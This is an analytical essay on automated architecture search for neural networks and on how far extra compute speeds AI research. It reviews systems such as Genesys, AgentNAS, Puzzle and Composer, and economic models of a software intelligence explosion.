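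ASI-Arch still seems better than a generic version of the same method. Xu and colleagues compared it with OpenEvolve, an open-source program that evolves code, giving each the same language model and 120 attempts. ASI-Arch produced valid designs in 37.4% of attempts, compared with 8.3% for OpenEvolve, and lowered the loss by 6.4% instead of 0.9%. Part of its advantage therefore comes from producing fewer invalid designs. A more direct test of the growth claim would compare the full system with the same language model working without memory or feedback.

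### A search at several sizes

Genesys, which Cheng and colleagues developed at the Allen Institute for AI and Dartmouth College, also searched for language-model architectures but judged them at more than one size. It defines the quality of a design B as

F(B) = (1/MK) × Σ_i Σ_j Perf(B, D_i, S_j)

which averages its performance on M tests (D_i) and K model sizes (S_j). The sizes ranged from 14 million to 350 million weights, and fewer designs advanced to each larger size. This reduces the risk of choosing a design that is good only when small, although 350 million weights is still small for a language model.

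Genesys stores each architecture as a tree of parts. A language model can replace one part, combine parts from two designs, or write a whole design from scratch. It draws on a library of 297 papers. A second language model reviews each proposal and sends weak ones back. Other models then plan, write and inspect the code. The search produced 1,162 new designs and trained 1,062 of them.

According to Cheng and colleagues, the best designs beat known architectures such as GPT-2 and Mamba2 on six of nine common tests. A model with a 50% chance of beating an equally good rival on each test would win at least six of the nine about 25% of the time. Beating several rivals at once is less likely, but picking the best of more than a thousand designs makes it more likely. The result suggests that a language model can write architectures about as good as established ones, which is much less than the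 brute-force argument implies.

### When new proposals stop helping

*Agentic Neural Architecture Search* compares a language model's proposals with a conventional search. In its system, AgentNAS, a language model first proposes up to 160 architectures, each with its own training settings. The model then divides the best one into up to 20 slots, each with up to eight alternative parts. A conventional evolutionary search then tries up to 160 combinations of these parts. The language model thus designs the search space, a task people previously did.

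The test covered 17 small and medium-sized tasks, such as recognising sounds, detecting cosmic rays in telescope images and predicting the results of chess games. AgentNAS beat the best published results on 11 of them. The main runs tried about 4,500 architectures and cost $988, or about 22 cents per trial, including $220 for the language model. The trials were short runs on old graphics chips, and the tasks did not include large networks or text generation.

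The language model's proposals improved quickly and then levelled off. For six tasks and three language models, the developers compared continuing with more proposals against switching to the conventional search once progress stopped. In several cases, switching gave better results for the same total number of trials. This supports a modest version of the case for brute force, in which systematically trying combinations can improve a good design that a language model has already found.

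Random search performed about as well as evolution in these spaces. On a task with tiled photographs, it reached 11.28% error after 160 trials. In einspace, an earlier and much more open search space, it still had 69.10% error after 1,000 trials, so the choice of space mattered far more than the number of trials.

The improvement varied a great deal from run to run. On a task with images projected onto a sphere, the conventional search lowered the error from 45.08% to 38.71% in the main run, a gain of 6.4 points, but the average gain over ten runs with different random numbers was only 2.2 points. The gain was statistically significant on three of the six tasks that were run ten times.

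### Many short trials or fewer long ones

A laboratory with more compute can run more small trials or make each trial longer. Peng, Zhang and colleagues at Meta compared these options in *Discovered, Not Designed* (2026). They used GPT-5.5 to propose changes to the code of a language model with 185 million weights. Full training used about 100 billion tokens.

The direct approach ran five searches that gave every candidate the full training, which left time for only 14 rounds per search. The alternative, Population Evolution, ran five searches of 100 rounds each on samples of 2% or 5% of the training text. When a change worked on one sample, the program retrained the model with that change on the other four samples and shared the results with all the searches. Changes that helped on at least two of those four moved on to two samples of about 10%, and those that passed both received the full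 training. Each approach used the same total compute, in the thousands of GPU-hours.

| Approach | Full training runs | Runs that improved accuracy by at least 1% | Best improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct search | 70 | 0 | 0.92% |
| Population Evolution | 39 | 13 | 2.48% |

These percentages are relative. The best change raised average accuracy by one percentage point, from about 40.25% to 41.25%. The result supports searching with many low-compute trials, but these trials shortened the training run and kept the network the same size, so they don't show that a change found in a small network would help a large one.

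The comparison rests on one completed search per approach and a single baseline run. Peng and colleagues tuned the baseline's settings on the samples but not for full training, because that would have required too much compute. The baseline's learning rate in the full run was less than half the tuned rates, so some changes may have helped by compensating for poor settings. A weak baseline could make the gains from both searches look larger, but it can't explain why Population Evolution beat the direct search, since both used the same baseline. In a parallel experiment on a model that also processes images, 57 of 61 full runs passed, which suggests the baseline there was easy to beat.

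Another experiment in the same paper shows how a search can pick methods that scored well by chance. It searched for better reinforcement-learning methods for a small programming model. The best one raised the number of solved problems from an average of 11.3 to 15 out of 408, an increase of 32%. On 632 new problems with a larger model, the best candidate from Population Evolution solved 23.10%, and the unmodified method solved 23.26%.

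### Architecture changes and training changes

Peng and colleagues let the search change the architecture, the optimizer (the rule that turns slopes into changes in the weights) and other parts of training. The 13 successful changes adjusted the optimizer, altered the settings of the position encoding, which represents word order, or averaged the weights from several late points in training. Only the position encoding is part of the architecture, and the changes to it kept the existing attention layers. The best result came from averaging weights over roughly the last 20% of training, an established technique.

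Autoresearch, a project that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, had a similar outcome. Karpathy (2026) explains that a coding agent edits the training program of a small language model, trains the model for five minutes, keeps the edit if the result improves, and repeats. An agent left running for two days carried out 700 experiments and found 20 improvements, according to Fortune (2026). Together, the improvements made training 11% faster for a larger but still small model. At the rate Epoch AI gives, chip performance per dollar improves by about as much in three and a half months.

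Most of the known improvements were changes to settings. A chart from an earlier run, reproduced on the website Garry's List, shows 15 successful changes out of 83, including a smaller batch size and a longer period of decreasing learning rates. The Bitcoin Street Journal's *Karpathy reports 11% improvement in nanochat’s leaderboard time via autoresearch* (2026) mentions a missing scaling factor in attention and a missing restraint on some weights. Adding the scaling factor changes the architecture slightly, but it is closer to a correction than a new design. The five-minute limit also influences what the agent finds. Halving the batch size allowed more training steps in that time, but it may not help in a much longer run.

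| System | Candidates | Baseline | Best reported result | What changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI-Arch | 1,773 | DeltaNet | 0.97 points higher | Architecture |
| Genesys | 1,062 trained | GPT-2, Mamba2 and others | ahead on 6 of 9 tests | Architecture |
| AgentNAS | about 4,500 for 17 tasks | best published results | ahead on 11 of 17 tasks | Architecture and training settings |
| Population Evolution | 500 proposals | Gemma 3-style model, untuned at full scale | 1 point higher | Mostly training |
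| Autoresearch | 700 | Karpathy's training program | 11% faster training | Mostly settings |

ASI-Arch and Genesys found new architectures partly because they searched only for architectures. ASI-Arch kept the training settings fixed, so it could not test whether better settings would have helped DeltaNet as much as a new layer did. When agents could change both the architecture and the training of an ordinary Transformer, most of their known gains came from changes to the training, probably because people had already spent years improving the architecture.

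AgentNAS is the main exception. It took the first architecture the language model proposed for each of six tasks and spent 160 trials tuning only the training settings. It compared this with 160 trials that could also change the architecture. Changing the architecture gave the better result on five of the six tasks. On the tiled photographs, tuning alone lowered the error from 69.64% to 57.23%, while tuning and changing the architecture lowered it to 11.20%. The starting designs were first attempts at unfamiliar problems, so they had much more room for improvement than a Transformer trained on text.

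## Which architectures came into use and how they were found

Companies have adopted architectures found by automated search mainly where a network had to run fast on particular hardware. Adoption is only a rough measure of quality, because developers also favour designs that their software and chips already support. But it is a harder test than most benchmarks, because a company that puts a network into a product has to train it at full size and pay to run it.

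### Networks for phones and photographs

The clearest successes date from 2019. One is MobileNetV3, a pair of image-recognition networks for phones. Howard, Sandler and colleagues (2019), in *Searching for MobileNetV3*, combined two automated searches with a good deal of work by hand. The first search used the method behind MnasNet, Google's earlier phone network, which gives each candidate m the reward

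ACC(m) × [LAT(m) / TAR]^w

where ACC is accuracy, LAT is the time per image on a phone and TAR is the target time. The exponent w is negative, so slower networks earn less. For the larger network, this search gave results so similar to MnasNet's that Howard and colleagues simply reused a MnasNet design. For the smaller one, they changed w from −0.07 to −0.15 and searched again.

The second search, NetAdapt, narrowed individual layers. At each step it generated several slightly faster versions of the network, trained each one briefly and kept the one that lost the least accuracy for the time it saved. Training the versions for longer improved their scores during the search but did not change the final network's accuracy.

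The larger MobileNetV3 took 51 milliseconds per image on a Pixel 1 phone, compared with 71 milliseconds for the MnasNet design it started from, and both had 75.2% accuracy. Redesigning the first and last layers by hand saved about 9 milliseconds, nearly half of the difference. Howard and colleagues note that the search space did not include these changes. They also replaced ReLU in the second half of the network with a function they had devised for phones, which raised accuracy from 74.5% to 75.2% and added about a millisecond.

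The other success, EfficientNet, owed even more to a rule that people worked out. Tan and Le (2019), in *EfficientNet*, searched only for the smallest of eight networks, B0. They used MnasNet's search space and rewarded candidates for accuracy and for needing little arithmetic. To produce the larger networks, B1 to B7, they multiplied B0's dimensions:

depth × 1.2^φ, width × 1.1^φ, image resolution × 1.15^φ

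Raising φ by one enlarges the network and roughly doubles its arithmetic. Tan and Le chose the three constants by trying a small grid of values on B0. They expected a search around a large network to give better constants but thought it would take too much computation.

B0 classified 77.1% of ImageNet's test images correctly, compared with 76.0% for the hand-made ResNet-50, which needs about eleven times as much arithmetic. B7 reached 84.3%, which equalled the record held by an enlarged AmoebaNet. B7 has 66 million weights, and that AmoebaNet has 557 million. The search therefore supplied an efficient starting point, and most of the rise to 84.3% came with scaling.

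Hand-made designs soon became competitive again. In *Designing Network Design Spaces* (2020), Radosavovic and colleagues trained samples of random networks and turned the patterns they found among the good ones into simple design rules. The resulting RegNets beat EfficientNets under comparable training settings and ran up to five times faster on GPUs. *Revisiting ResNets* (2021), by Bello and colleagues, raised the accuracy of one ResNet from 79.0% to 82.2% through better training alone, then to 83.4% with two small, well-known changes to the architecture. The resulting family of networks matched EfficientNets in accuracy and ran 1.7 to 2.7 times faster on Google's TPUs.

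EfficientNet was slower partly because its search rewarded networks for doing less arithmetic. Tan and Le chose this measure because they weren't targeting particular hardware, but a network that does less arithmetic can still run slower if it spends more time moving data. Google used search again to design fast networks, including EfficientNetV2 (2021) and MobileNetV4 (2024). The largest change in image recognition after 2019 came from researchers applying the Transformer to images, rather than from architecture search.

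### Cutting down a finished language model

NVIDIA's researchers avoid training many candidate language models from scratch by starting their search from an already trained model. In *Puzzle*, Bercovich, Ronen and colleagues (2024) began with Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, which has 80 layers. Each layer has an attention part and a feed-forward part, which processes every token separately. Puzzle offers six versions of the attention part and nine of the feed-forward part, including the original, several smaller versions, a single matrix multiplication and leaving the part out. That makes 54 options per layer and 54^80 possible models, or about 10^138.

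No computer could try them all, and Puzzle doesn't attempt it. The method has three stages:

1. Train each alternative part separately to imitate the output of the original part. This takes about 1,200 small training jobs instead of the 4,320 that every combination within a layer would need.
2. Estimate how much each replacement harms the model, and calculate the best combination that meets the limits on speed and memory.
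3. Train the assembled model as a whole to imitate the original.

In simplified form, the second stage solves

minimise Σ_i Σ_j s_ij x_ij, subject to Σ_i Σ_j c_ij x_ij ≤ B

where x_ij is 1 if layer i uses option j and 0 otherwise, with one option per layer. s_ij is the estimated harm, c_ij is the cost in time or memory, and B is the budget. The calculation is fast because it assumes that the harm from different layers adds up. Bercovich and colleagues acknowledge that parts trained separately may not work well together, which is why the third stage is necessary.

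In the developers' own tests, the resulting models, with 51 and 49 billion weights, generated text 2.17 times as fast as the original and kept 98.4% of its benchmark accuracy. Each fits on one H100 chip. Training them took at most 45 billion tokens, 0.3% of what Meta had used for the original. A search over 10^138 designs was therefore feasible on existing hardware, but only because every design was a reduced copy of a model that already worked.

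NVIDIA still uses search in this way. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) describes how the company reduced a model from 120 billion weights to 74 billion to fit in a local computer's memory. A small network called a router learns which parts of the model to keep. Its training combines two losses, one for departing from the original model's output and one for missing the memory budget.

### Replacing attention in a finished model

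Jet-Nemotron, also from NVIDIA, changes the kind of layer as well as its size. Standard attention keeps the keys and values of all earlier tokens in a store called the KV cache. When the text is long, a chip spends more time reading this cache than doing arithmetic. In *Jet-Nemotron*, Gu, Hu and colleagues (2025) wanted to replace most of the attention layers in Alibaba's Qwen2.5 with linear attention, which needs much less memory.

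The researchers froze the feed-forward parts and trained a supernet that contained both standard and linear attention in every layer. They found that only two or three layers needed standard attention for tasks that involve finding facts in a text. They then considered six human-designed kinds of linear attention and excluded RWKV7 before testing its accuracy, because it trained at half the speed of the others. Its slowness was possibly due to poorly optimised code, so Hooker's hardware lottery can affect a search even before accuracy is tested. Of the remaining five, Gated DeltaNet was the most accurate overall.

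Gu and colleagues next designed their own layer, JetBlock, by adding a convolution to Gated DeltaNet. The convolution's pattern detectors depend on the input. Finally, they varied the number of attention heads (parallel copies of the attention calculation) and the sizes of the keys and values, while keeping the cache the same size.

| Linear attention layer | General knowledge (MMLU) | Maths | Finding facts | Common sense |
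|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gated DeltaNet | 55.6 | 32.3 | 69.3 | 58.7 |
| JetBlock | 56.3 | 32.8 | 69.9 | 58.5 |
| JetBlock with searched dimensions | 58.1 | 34.9 | 70.4 | 59.5 |

The new layer, which people designed, raised the score by less than a point on every test. Searching for better dimensions raised it more than the layer did on three of the four tests, though it also gave the model more weights.

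Gu and colleagues report that the finished 2-billion-weight model generates text 47 times as fast as Qwen3-1.7B, with 64,000 tokens of context on an H100. This comparison favours the new model because Qwen3-1.7B's cache is four times as large as that of Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model they started from. In the same measurements, Qwen2.5-1.5B is already four times as fast as Qwen3-1.7B, so the conversion made it about 12 times as fast, which is still a large gain. The average maths score rose from 38.4 for Qwen2.5-1.5B to 49.6, but this gain in accuracy is harder to interpret because Gu and colleagues had also trained the new model on another 400 billion tokens, including extra maths and programming.

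They concede that designs found this way may not be the best for training from scratch, but argue that the method is still a useful filter, because a layer that fails inside a finished model is unlikely to succeed in a new one. That seems plausible for layers that resemble attention. But a layer that needs very different feed-forward parts around it would fail the test even if it could work well in a new model.

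### Searching for a mixture of layers

Liquid AI, a company that builds models for phones and laptops, has searched for complete language models. *STAR* (2024) describes an evolutionary search over layers of the form

y = T(x) × x

where T is a matrix whose entries can depend on the input x. Attention, convolution and several recurrent designs all fit this description, so the search can vary how the entries depend on the input, how the matrix mixes information between tokens, and how the layers connect. It looked for models with high quality and few weights. This is one of the broadest spaces in the recent searches, and the best design mixed convolutions, attention, recurrent layers and feed-forward parts.

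The company's later models are simpler. According to the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025), engineers measured candidates on real devices and looked for the best balance of quality, speed and peak memory. They found that short convolutions in most layers and standard attention in a few were enough. The search could also use newer, more elaborate layers, but adding linear attention or state-space layers (the family that includes Mamba2) was unnecessary. The attention layers use grouped queries, an existing technique that shrinks the cache by sharing keys and values between heads. Liquid released models with 350 million to 8.3 billion weights and reports that they run up to twice as fast on ordinary processors as other models of similar size.

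The result applies to Liquid's devices and speed limits, and other hardware may favour other designs. *LLMForge* (2026) describes a search that can target several kinds of hardware to find language models for local devices. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) describes one search for small models with fast responses and another for models that get the most from a given number of weights. The second search found a design that beat every 500-million-weight model in the comparison by at least 1.21 points on common-sense questions.

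Meta's *Composer* (Acun, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) was closer to the brute-force proposal because it searched small networks for a design to train from scratch at a larger size. It kept the attention and feed-forward parts of Meta's Llama 3.2 and varied only their order and proportions. A standard Transformer alternates the two parts. *Composer* tried other arrangements in networks with 6 or 16 layers, scored them on the artificial tasks that Poli and colleagues had assembled, and combined the best ones into a pattern. It then repeated or stretched that pattern to build models about a thousand times larger.

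The shorter search chose two attention layers followed by four feed-forward layers. These are the results for models with about a billion weights:

| Design | Loss | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 | 2.80 | 58.69 |
| STAR's best design | not reported | 59 |
| Sandwich Transformer | 2.77 | 59.88 |
| Composer, pattern repeated | 2.77 | 60.83 |
| Composer, pattern stretched | 2.77 | 60.76 |

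(STAR's scores come from Liquid's own paper and a different training text, so they are only roughly comparable.)

Composer's designs also have fewer attention layers than Llama, which reduces the cache by a factor of 1.69 and the response time by a factor of 1.33. These savings may matter more than the loss, because an older design, the Sandwich Transformer, achieves the same loss. In 2020, Ofir Press and colleagues trained Transformers with their parts in random order and noticed that the better ones tended to have more attention near the input and more feed-forward parts near the output. They used this pattern to design the Sandwich Transformer. Composer's designs have higher test accuracy, but nearly three-quarters of the lead comes from one science test.

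Acun and colleagues also found that a small search can easily go wrong. When they scored 4-million-weight networks on ordinary web text, the winning design barely beat Llama at a billion weights, and its advantage shrank with more training. Searching with larger networks worked but took more than 25 GPU-days, over eight times as much compute as searching with the artificial tasks. They report a correlation of 0.97 between the small-scale ranking and the ranking at a billion weights, but they calculated it from a handful of designs chosen from across the ranking. These included one with only attention layers and one with none, and almost any test would have placed both near the bottom. Acun and colleagues leave long texts and complex reasoning to later research, so they have not yet shown that Composer can find a network that reasons better.

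### Designs that people found

The architecture that all these searches modify came from a small group at Google. In *Attention Is All You Need* (2017), Vaswani and colleagues removed the recurrent layers from a translation network and relied on attention, which researchers had previously added to recurrent networks. Their large model trained for three and a half days on eight P100 GPUs, or 28 GPU-days. The NASNet search, also from 2017, used 2,000 GPU-days on the same kind of chip.

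That comparison leaves out the many Transformer variants that failed. The paper's contribution note credits Niki Parmar with having "designed, implemented, tuned and evaluated countless model variants", and the published tests include some of these. A model with a single attention head scored 0.9 BLEU below the best setting, and too many heads also lowered the score. Learned position codes did about as well as fixed ones. The researchers were therefore running their own search, but they chose each variant for a reason and started from the idea that attention might make recurrence unnecessary.

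A mixture-of-experts layer contains many alternative feed-forward parts, called experts, and a router that sends each token to a few of them. The model can then have far more weights than it uses for any one token. Robert Jacobs and colleagues proposed combining experts in 1991, and Noam Shazeer and colleagues applied the idea to very large language networks in 2017. Their router tended to send nearly everything to the same few experts, which then received more training, so the router chose them even more often. Shazeer and colleagues added a penalty for uneven use and tested several strengths of it, all of which worked much better than no penalty.

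Shazeer also improved the feed-forward part, in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020). The usual version multiplies the input by a matrix and applies a function such as ReLU. A gated version multiplies the result, number by number, by a second set of values calculated from the same input:

output = f(xW) × (xV)

Here W and V are matrices of weights. Shazeer tried five choices of f and made the matrices smaller so that every model had the same number of weights. The best gated version lowered the loss from 1.677 to 1.633. He had no theory of why it worked and attributed the success to "divine benevolence". Llama and many other language models now use one of these versions, so one person found a lasting improvement with a handful of trials.

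DeepSeek's compressed attention took more effort. The model stores a short list of numbers for each token and calculates the keys and values from it, instead of storing them in full. DeepSeek introduced the method in 2024 and reported that it helped make the new model's cache 93.3% smaller than an earlier model's. The company compared it with standard attention at two model sizes, the larger with about 250 billion weights, and found that it was more accurate and needed a smaller cache. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr that the idea came from a young researcher studying how attention had developed, and that a team then needed several months to make it work.

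### Refinements and new kinds of network

In the language models described here, search selected, shrank or rearranged parts that people had invented. Puzzle can only remove or reduce parts of Llama, and Composer can only reorder them. Jet-Nemotron's one new layer was designed by hand. Even LFM2, whose developers could choose among many kinds of layer, uses convolutions and attention. Such searches are useful, especially when speed can be measured exactly and there are too many combinations to compare by hand, but they give little support to the idea that brute force would find a new kind of reasoning system.

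The best counterexamples are small components, each a change to a single function inside a layer. In 2017, Ramachandran, Zoph and Le searched automatically for a replacement for ReLU and found swish, which multiplies a number by an S-shaped function of itself. MobileNetV3 uses a simplified version, and Llama uses swish in its gated feed-forward parts. But two groups had already proposed essentially the same function by hand, and in Shazeer's tests, a gate with a different hand-made function did as well as the one with swish. Squared ReLU, from Primer's search, is a stronger example because NVIDIA adopted it in its Nemotron-4 language models.

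People also recombine existing parts. Attention and skip connections were already known in 2017, so a search space that included them could have contained the Transformer, but a search might not have found it. The search space in "The Evolved Transformer" (So et al., 2019) contained the Transformer, and the searches that started from random designs never found anything as good as it.

The record is a partly unfair test of search. Thousands of researchers have spent years inventing and tuning layers by hand, while only a few groups have run large searches for language models. Gu and colleagues attribute this scarcity to the cost of training, which faster hardware would reduce. Searched designs with unusual operations are also at a disadvantage because of the hardware lottery, the tendency for ideas to succeed because they suit the available hardware.

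The public record is also incomplete. OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 (2023) gives no details of the model's architecture, citing competition and safety, and other closed laboratories also keep their methods for choosing architectures private. A laboratory could have found an important new design by search without disclosing it. The published evidence comes mostly from open models and from companies with reasons to advertise small, fast models, which probably makes search look more specialised in efficiency than it is.

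## How far AI research speeds up with more compute

A laboratory can use extra compute to test training data, optimizers and reinforcement-learning methods as well as architectures. People who forecast AI progress ask how much faster all of this research would go with more compute.

### What laboratories already spend on experiments

Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent nearly $7 billion on computing in 2024, about $5 billion of it on research and development. The figures come from investor documents that journalists saw, and they include projections for the last quarter. Denain and Wu (2026) estimate in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* that the runs that produced OpenAI's released models accounted for 9.6% of the $5 billion. At two smaller Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, the shares were 22.6% and 12.3%.

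The other 90% of OpenAI's spending is an upper limit on what it spent on experiments, because it also includes generating training data and training models that the company never released. Experiments also tend to leave chips idle for longer than final training runs do, so they probably account for a smaller share of the arithmetic performed than of the spending.

OpenAI's research spending was expected to reach about $9 billion in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5*. The company evidently thinks more experiments are worth paying for, but the spending figure doesn't show how much those experiments speed up research.

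### Compute and researchers as two inputs

Economists use a production function to describe how inputs combine to make an output. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, apply a standard one to AI research:

F(K, L) = [γ × K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1 − γ) × L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

K is research compute, L is research labour, and F is the effective research effort they produce together. γ is the weight on compute, between 0 and 1. σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. The function is called constant elasticity of substitution because σ is assumed to stay the same however much of each input a laboratory has. When σ equals 1, the formula becomes K^γ × L^(1−γ).

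Suppose compute and researchers have equal weights, so γ = 0.5, and both start at 1. With σ = 0.5, the exponent on K is −1. If the laboratory gets a thousand times more compute but no more researchers, research effort rises from 1 to 1 / (0.5/1,000 + 0.5), or just under 2.

| Increase in compute | Effort at σ = 0.5 | Effort at σ = 1 | Effort at σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 4.3 |
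| 1,000 times | 2.0 | 32 | 266 |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 | 1,000 | about 250,000 |

If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and the scarce one limits how far research can speed up. In the first column, a tenfold increase in compute delivers most of the possible gain, because the researchers can't think of enough good experiments or make sense of the results. If σ is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, and enough compute can make up for a shortage of ideas. The brute-force argument assumes that σ is high.

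Research effort is not the same as progress. In Whitfill and Wu's model, algorithms improve at the rate

Ȧ = θ × A^φ × F^λ

where A is the quality of the algorithms, Ȧ is how fast it rises, and θ is a constant. λ is 1 or less and allows for duplicated work. If λ were 0.5, a 266-fold increase in effort would speed up progress only 16-fold. φ describes whether earlier discoveries make later ones easier. If φ is below 1, each further percentage improvement takes more effort than the last. A single jump in compute would then cause a burst of rapid progress that gradually fades.

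### Two estimates of the elasticity

The most direct way to measure σ would be to randomly assign research teams different amounts of staff and compute, then compare their progress. Such an experiment would be expensive, and no laboratory has published one. Ho and Whitfill argue in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* that the debate rests on weaker data and assumptions than most people realise.

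Whitfill and Wu instead looked at how laboratories responded to prices. If a company chooses the cheapest mix of inputs, then

ln(K / L) = σ × ln(w / r) + constant

where w is the wage and r is the price of compute. Suppose wages double relative to the price of compute. A company with σ = 2 would use four times as much compute per researcher, while one with σ = 0.5 would use only 1.4 times as much.

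They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their first model uses compute as an input, as in the formula above. Their second replaces it with the number of near-frontier experiments a laboratory can afford, which they calculate by dividing research compute by the compute used for training. The reasoning is that as the best models grow, useful experiments have to grow too. These are the estimates of σ:

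| Version of the analysis | Compute as the input | Near-frontier experiments as the input |
|---|---|---|
| All observations | 2.58 | −0.10 |
| 2020 onwards | 1.49 | −0.77 |
| DeepMind only | 2.30 | −0.01 |
| Different calculation of compute prices | 0.89 | −0.13 |

The model doesn't allow a negative elasticity, but the estimate of −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If the elasticity is zero, extra compute doesn't help without extra researchers. With equal weights and fixed labour, a thousand times more compute would raise research effort about 330-fold at σ = 2.58 and not at all at σ = 0.

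The same history supports different conclusions under the two models. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and laboratories used far more of it per employee, which looks like substitution of compute for staff. But frontier models grew so fast that the price of one frontier-sized experiment rose faster than wages. Laboratories seem to have barely changed their mix of experiments and staff in response, which looks like strong complementarity between the two.

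The second result depends heavily on a guess about research compute. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, a ratio reported for OpenAI in 2024. The number of frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they acknowledge that the estimate could be badly wrong if the real ratio changed. Epoch AI's figures imply about nine dollars of other research for every dollar spent on final training runs, though the two sources may define research differently. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, the error would not affect the estimate, because it would only change the constant in the equation.

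There are also reasons to doubt the first result. If compute alone were the right input, adding the size of training runs to the equation should have made little difference to σ, but it changed the answer completely. Whitfill and Wu also describe the estimate of 0.89 as qualitatively similar to the others, though it falls slightly on the complements side of 1. The staff numbers include people who don't do research, and many of the wages come from job advertisements and salary websites. The four companies were all expanding rapidly, so it is hard to separate the effect of prices from everything else that was growing.

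### How much compute past ideas needed

Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, calculated how much compute researchers had used to develop 36 innovations that Meta's Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 later used in pretraining, the main stage of training on large amounts of text. For each innovation, he added up the compute used in the original paper's training runs and recorded the speed of the hardware.

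| Innovation | Compute in the original paper (FLOP) | Hardware speed (trillion FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|
| Byte-pair encoding, a way to split text into tokens | 9 × 10^18 | 23 |
| Transformer | 4 × 10^19 | 85 |
| RMSNorm, a simpler way to keep a network's numbers in range | 1.4 × 10^20 | 149 |
| FlashAttention, a faster way to calculate attention | 6.2 × 10^20 | 2,540 |
| ZeRO, a way to spread training across many chips | negligible | 50,000 |

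By this count, the Transformer took about 1/200 of the maximum compute estimated for Zoph and Le's 2016 search. Nine of the 36 innovations needed almost no training, mostly because they carry out the same calculation more efficiently. Researchers can check such a method in a few steps, although they may need many chips.

Barnett then asked which innovations would have been possible under a limit on compute. About half would have been possible if no project could use more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019, and about half if each project were limited to eight H100 chips. Eight H100s are nearly a hundred times as fast as the hardware used in the original Transformer paper, so that paper's experiments would easily have fit within the chip limit.

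These figures suggest that a shortage of compute did not hold back many of the ideas, but they leave out some of the compute used. Published papers rarely include all the failed attempts, and the first paper on an idea is often not the one that shows it works in large models. Barnett also had no data from closed laboratories. On the other hand, the figures could overstate the compute needed, because researchers with less of it might have managed with smaller experiments. Barnett found that, among innovations that needed a meaningful amount of compute, the amount grew by a factor of about 2.5 a year. If that continued, the median innovation of this kind would take 10^24 FLOP by 2028.

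Counting innovations also treats them all as equally valuable. Josephson (2025) argues in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* that the improvements that help most at large scale take the most compute to find and validate. The Transformer only partly fits this claim, because its advantage seems to grow with scale but its first experiments were small.

### Smaller and better-chosen experiments

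The disagreement about compute is sharpest in the debate over a "software intelligence explosion", in which AI systems improve their own software faster and faster on a fixed supply of chips. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) considers what would happen once AI could do every task in AI research. It uses a number r, the number of times software doubles in quality for each doubling of the total research done so far. If better software lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, each doubling takes

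2^(1/r − 1)

times as long as the one before. Progress accelerates if r is above 1 and slows down if it is below.

Forethought, a research organisation, first puts r at roughly 1 to 4, based partly on an estimate of 1.4 (range 0.8 to 2.4) for image recognition. But these figures come from years when compute was growing rapidly. Some of the progress credited to researchers may have come from the extra chips, which allowed more experiments and let people look for algorithms at sizes nobody had tried. Forethought therefore lowers its estimate to between 0.5 and 2 for a fixed supply of chips. That range includes both a slowdown and an explosion, since each doubling would take twice as long as the last at 0.5 and about 30% less time at 2.

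Forethought suggests several ways to work around a shortage of compute. More efficient algorithms reduce the compute each experiment needs. AI researchers could also find bugs before a run starts, stop it once the answer is clear, and learn more from the results. They could focus on methods that need little training, such as better instructions for existing models. They could also run small experiments and extrapolate, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute.

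The gain from more efficient algorithms disappears if only near-frontier experiments are useful. Whitfill and Wu point out that a better algorithm makes the final training run and the experiments more efficient by the same factor. If a laboratory uses the improvement to build a more capable model, it can run no more near-frontier experiments than before.

Extrapolating from small experiments is more promising, but it is easier to predict how one familiar design will behave than to choose between two unfamiliar ones, whose scaling curves may cross. In Whitfill and Wu's model, learning from experiments a thousandth of the frontier size makes research compute go a thousand times further. This is a one-time gain, so extrapolation would have to keep improving to keep relieving the bottleneck.

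Meta's Population Evolution search beat a direct search with equal compute by first testing changes on small samples of text. This gives some direct support for shorter experiments, but not for smaller models.

Some critics of the explosion argument use the production function to calculate a limit on the speedup. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, a 2025 research note that Forethought describes as rough, examines one such calculation, with σ of about 0.83. In it, even an unlimited number of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold if compute stayed fixed (2^5, or 32, with equal weights).

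That ceiling depends on the starting point. If the same formula were fitted to a hypothetical company with all of today's chips and one employee who thinks at a tenth of normal speed, it would imply that extra talent could make the company's research at most about 30 times faster. A real laboratory with thousands of staff would almost certainly be more than 30 times faster than this company. The formula's equal weights are a choice, and a laboratory short of researchers would need different ones. This objection is weaker if near-frontier experiments are the scarce input, because larger models have used up much of the growth in compute.

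Models of the feedback loop still don't settle how far more compute would speed up AI research. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (October 2026) leaves out experimental compute and acknowledges that it therefore can't describe when a shortage of experiments would prevent an intelligence explosion.

### Whether AI is already speeding up its own development

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate how close the feedback loop is to sustaining itself. Better models increase research effort, more effort produces better algorithms, and better algorithms produce better models. With compute and staff held fixed, progress accelerates if

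(return to research) × (gain in research effort per point of capability) × (points of capability per unit of algorithmic progress) > 1

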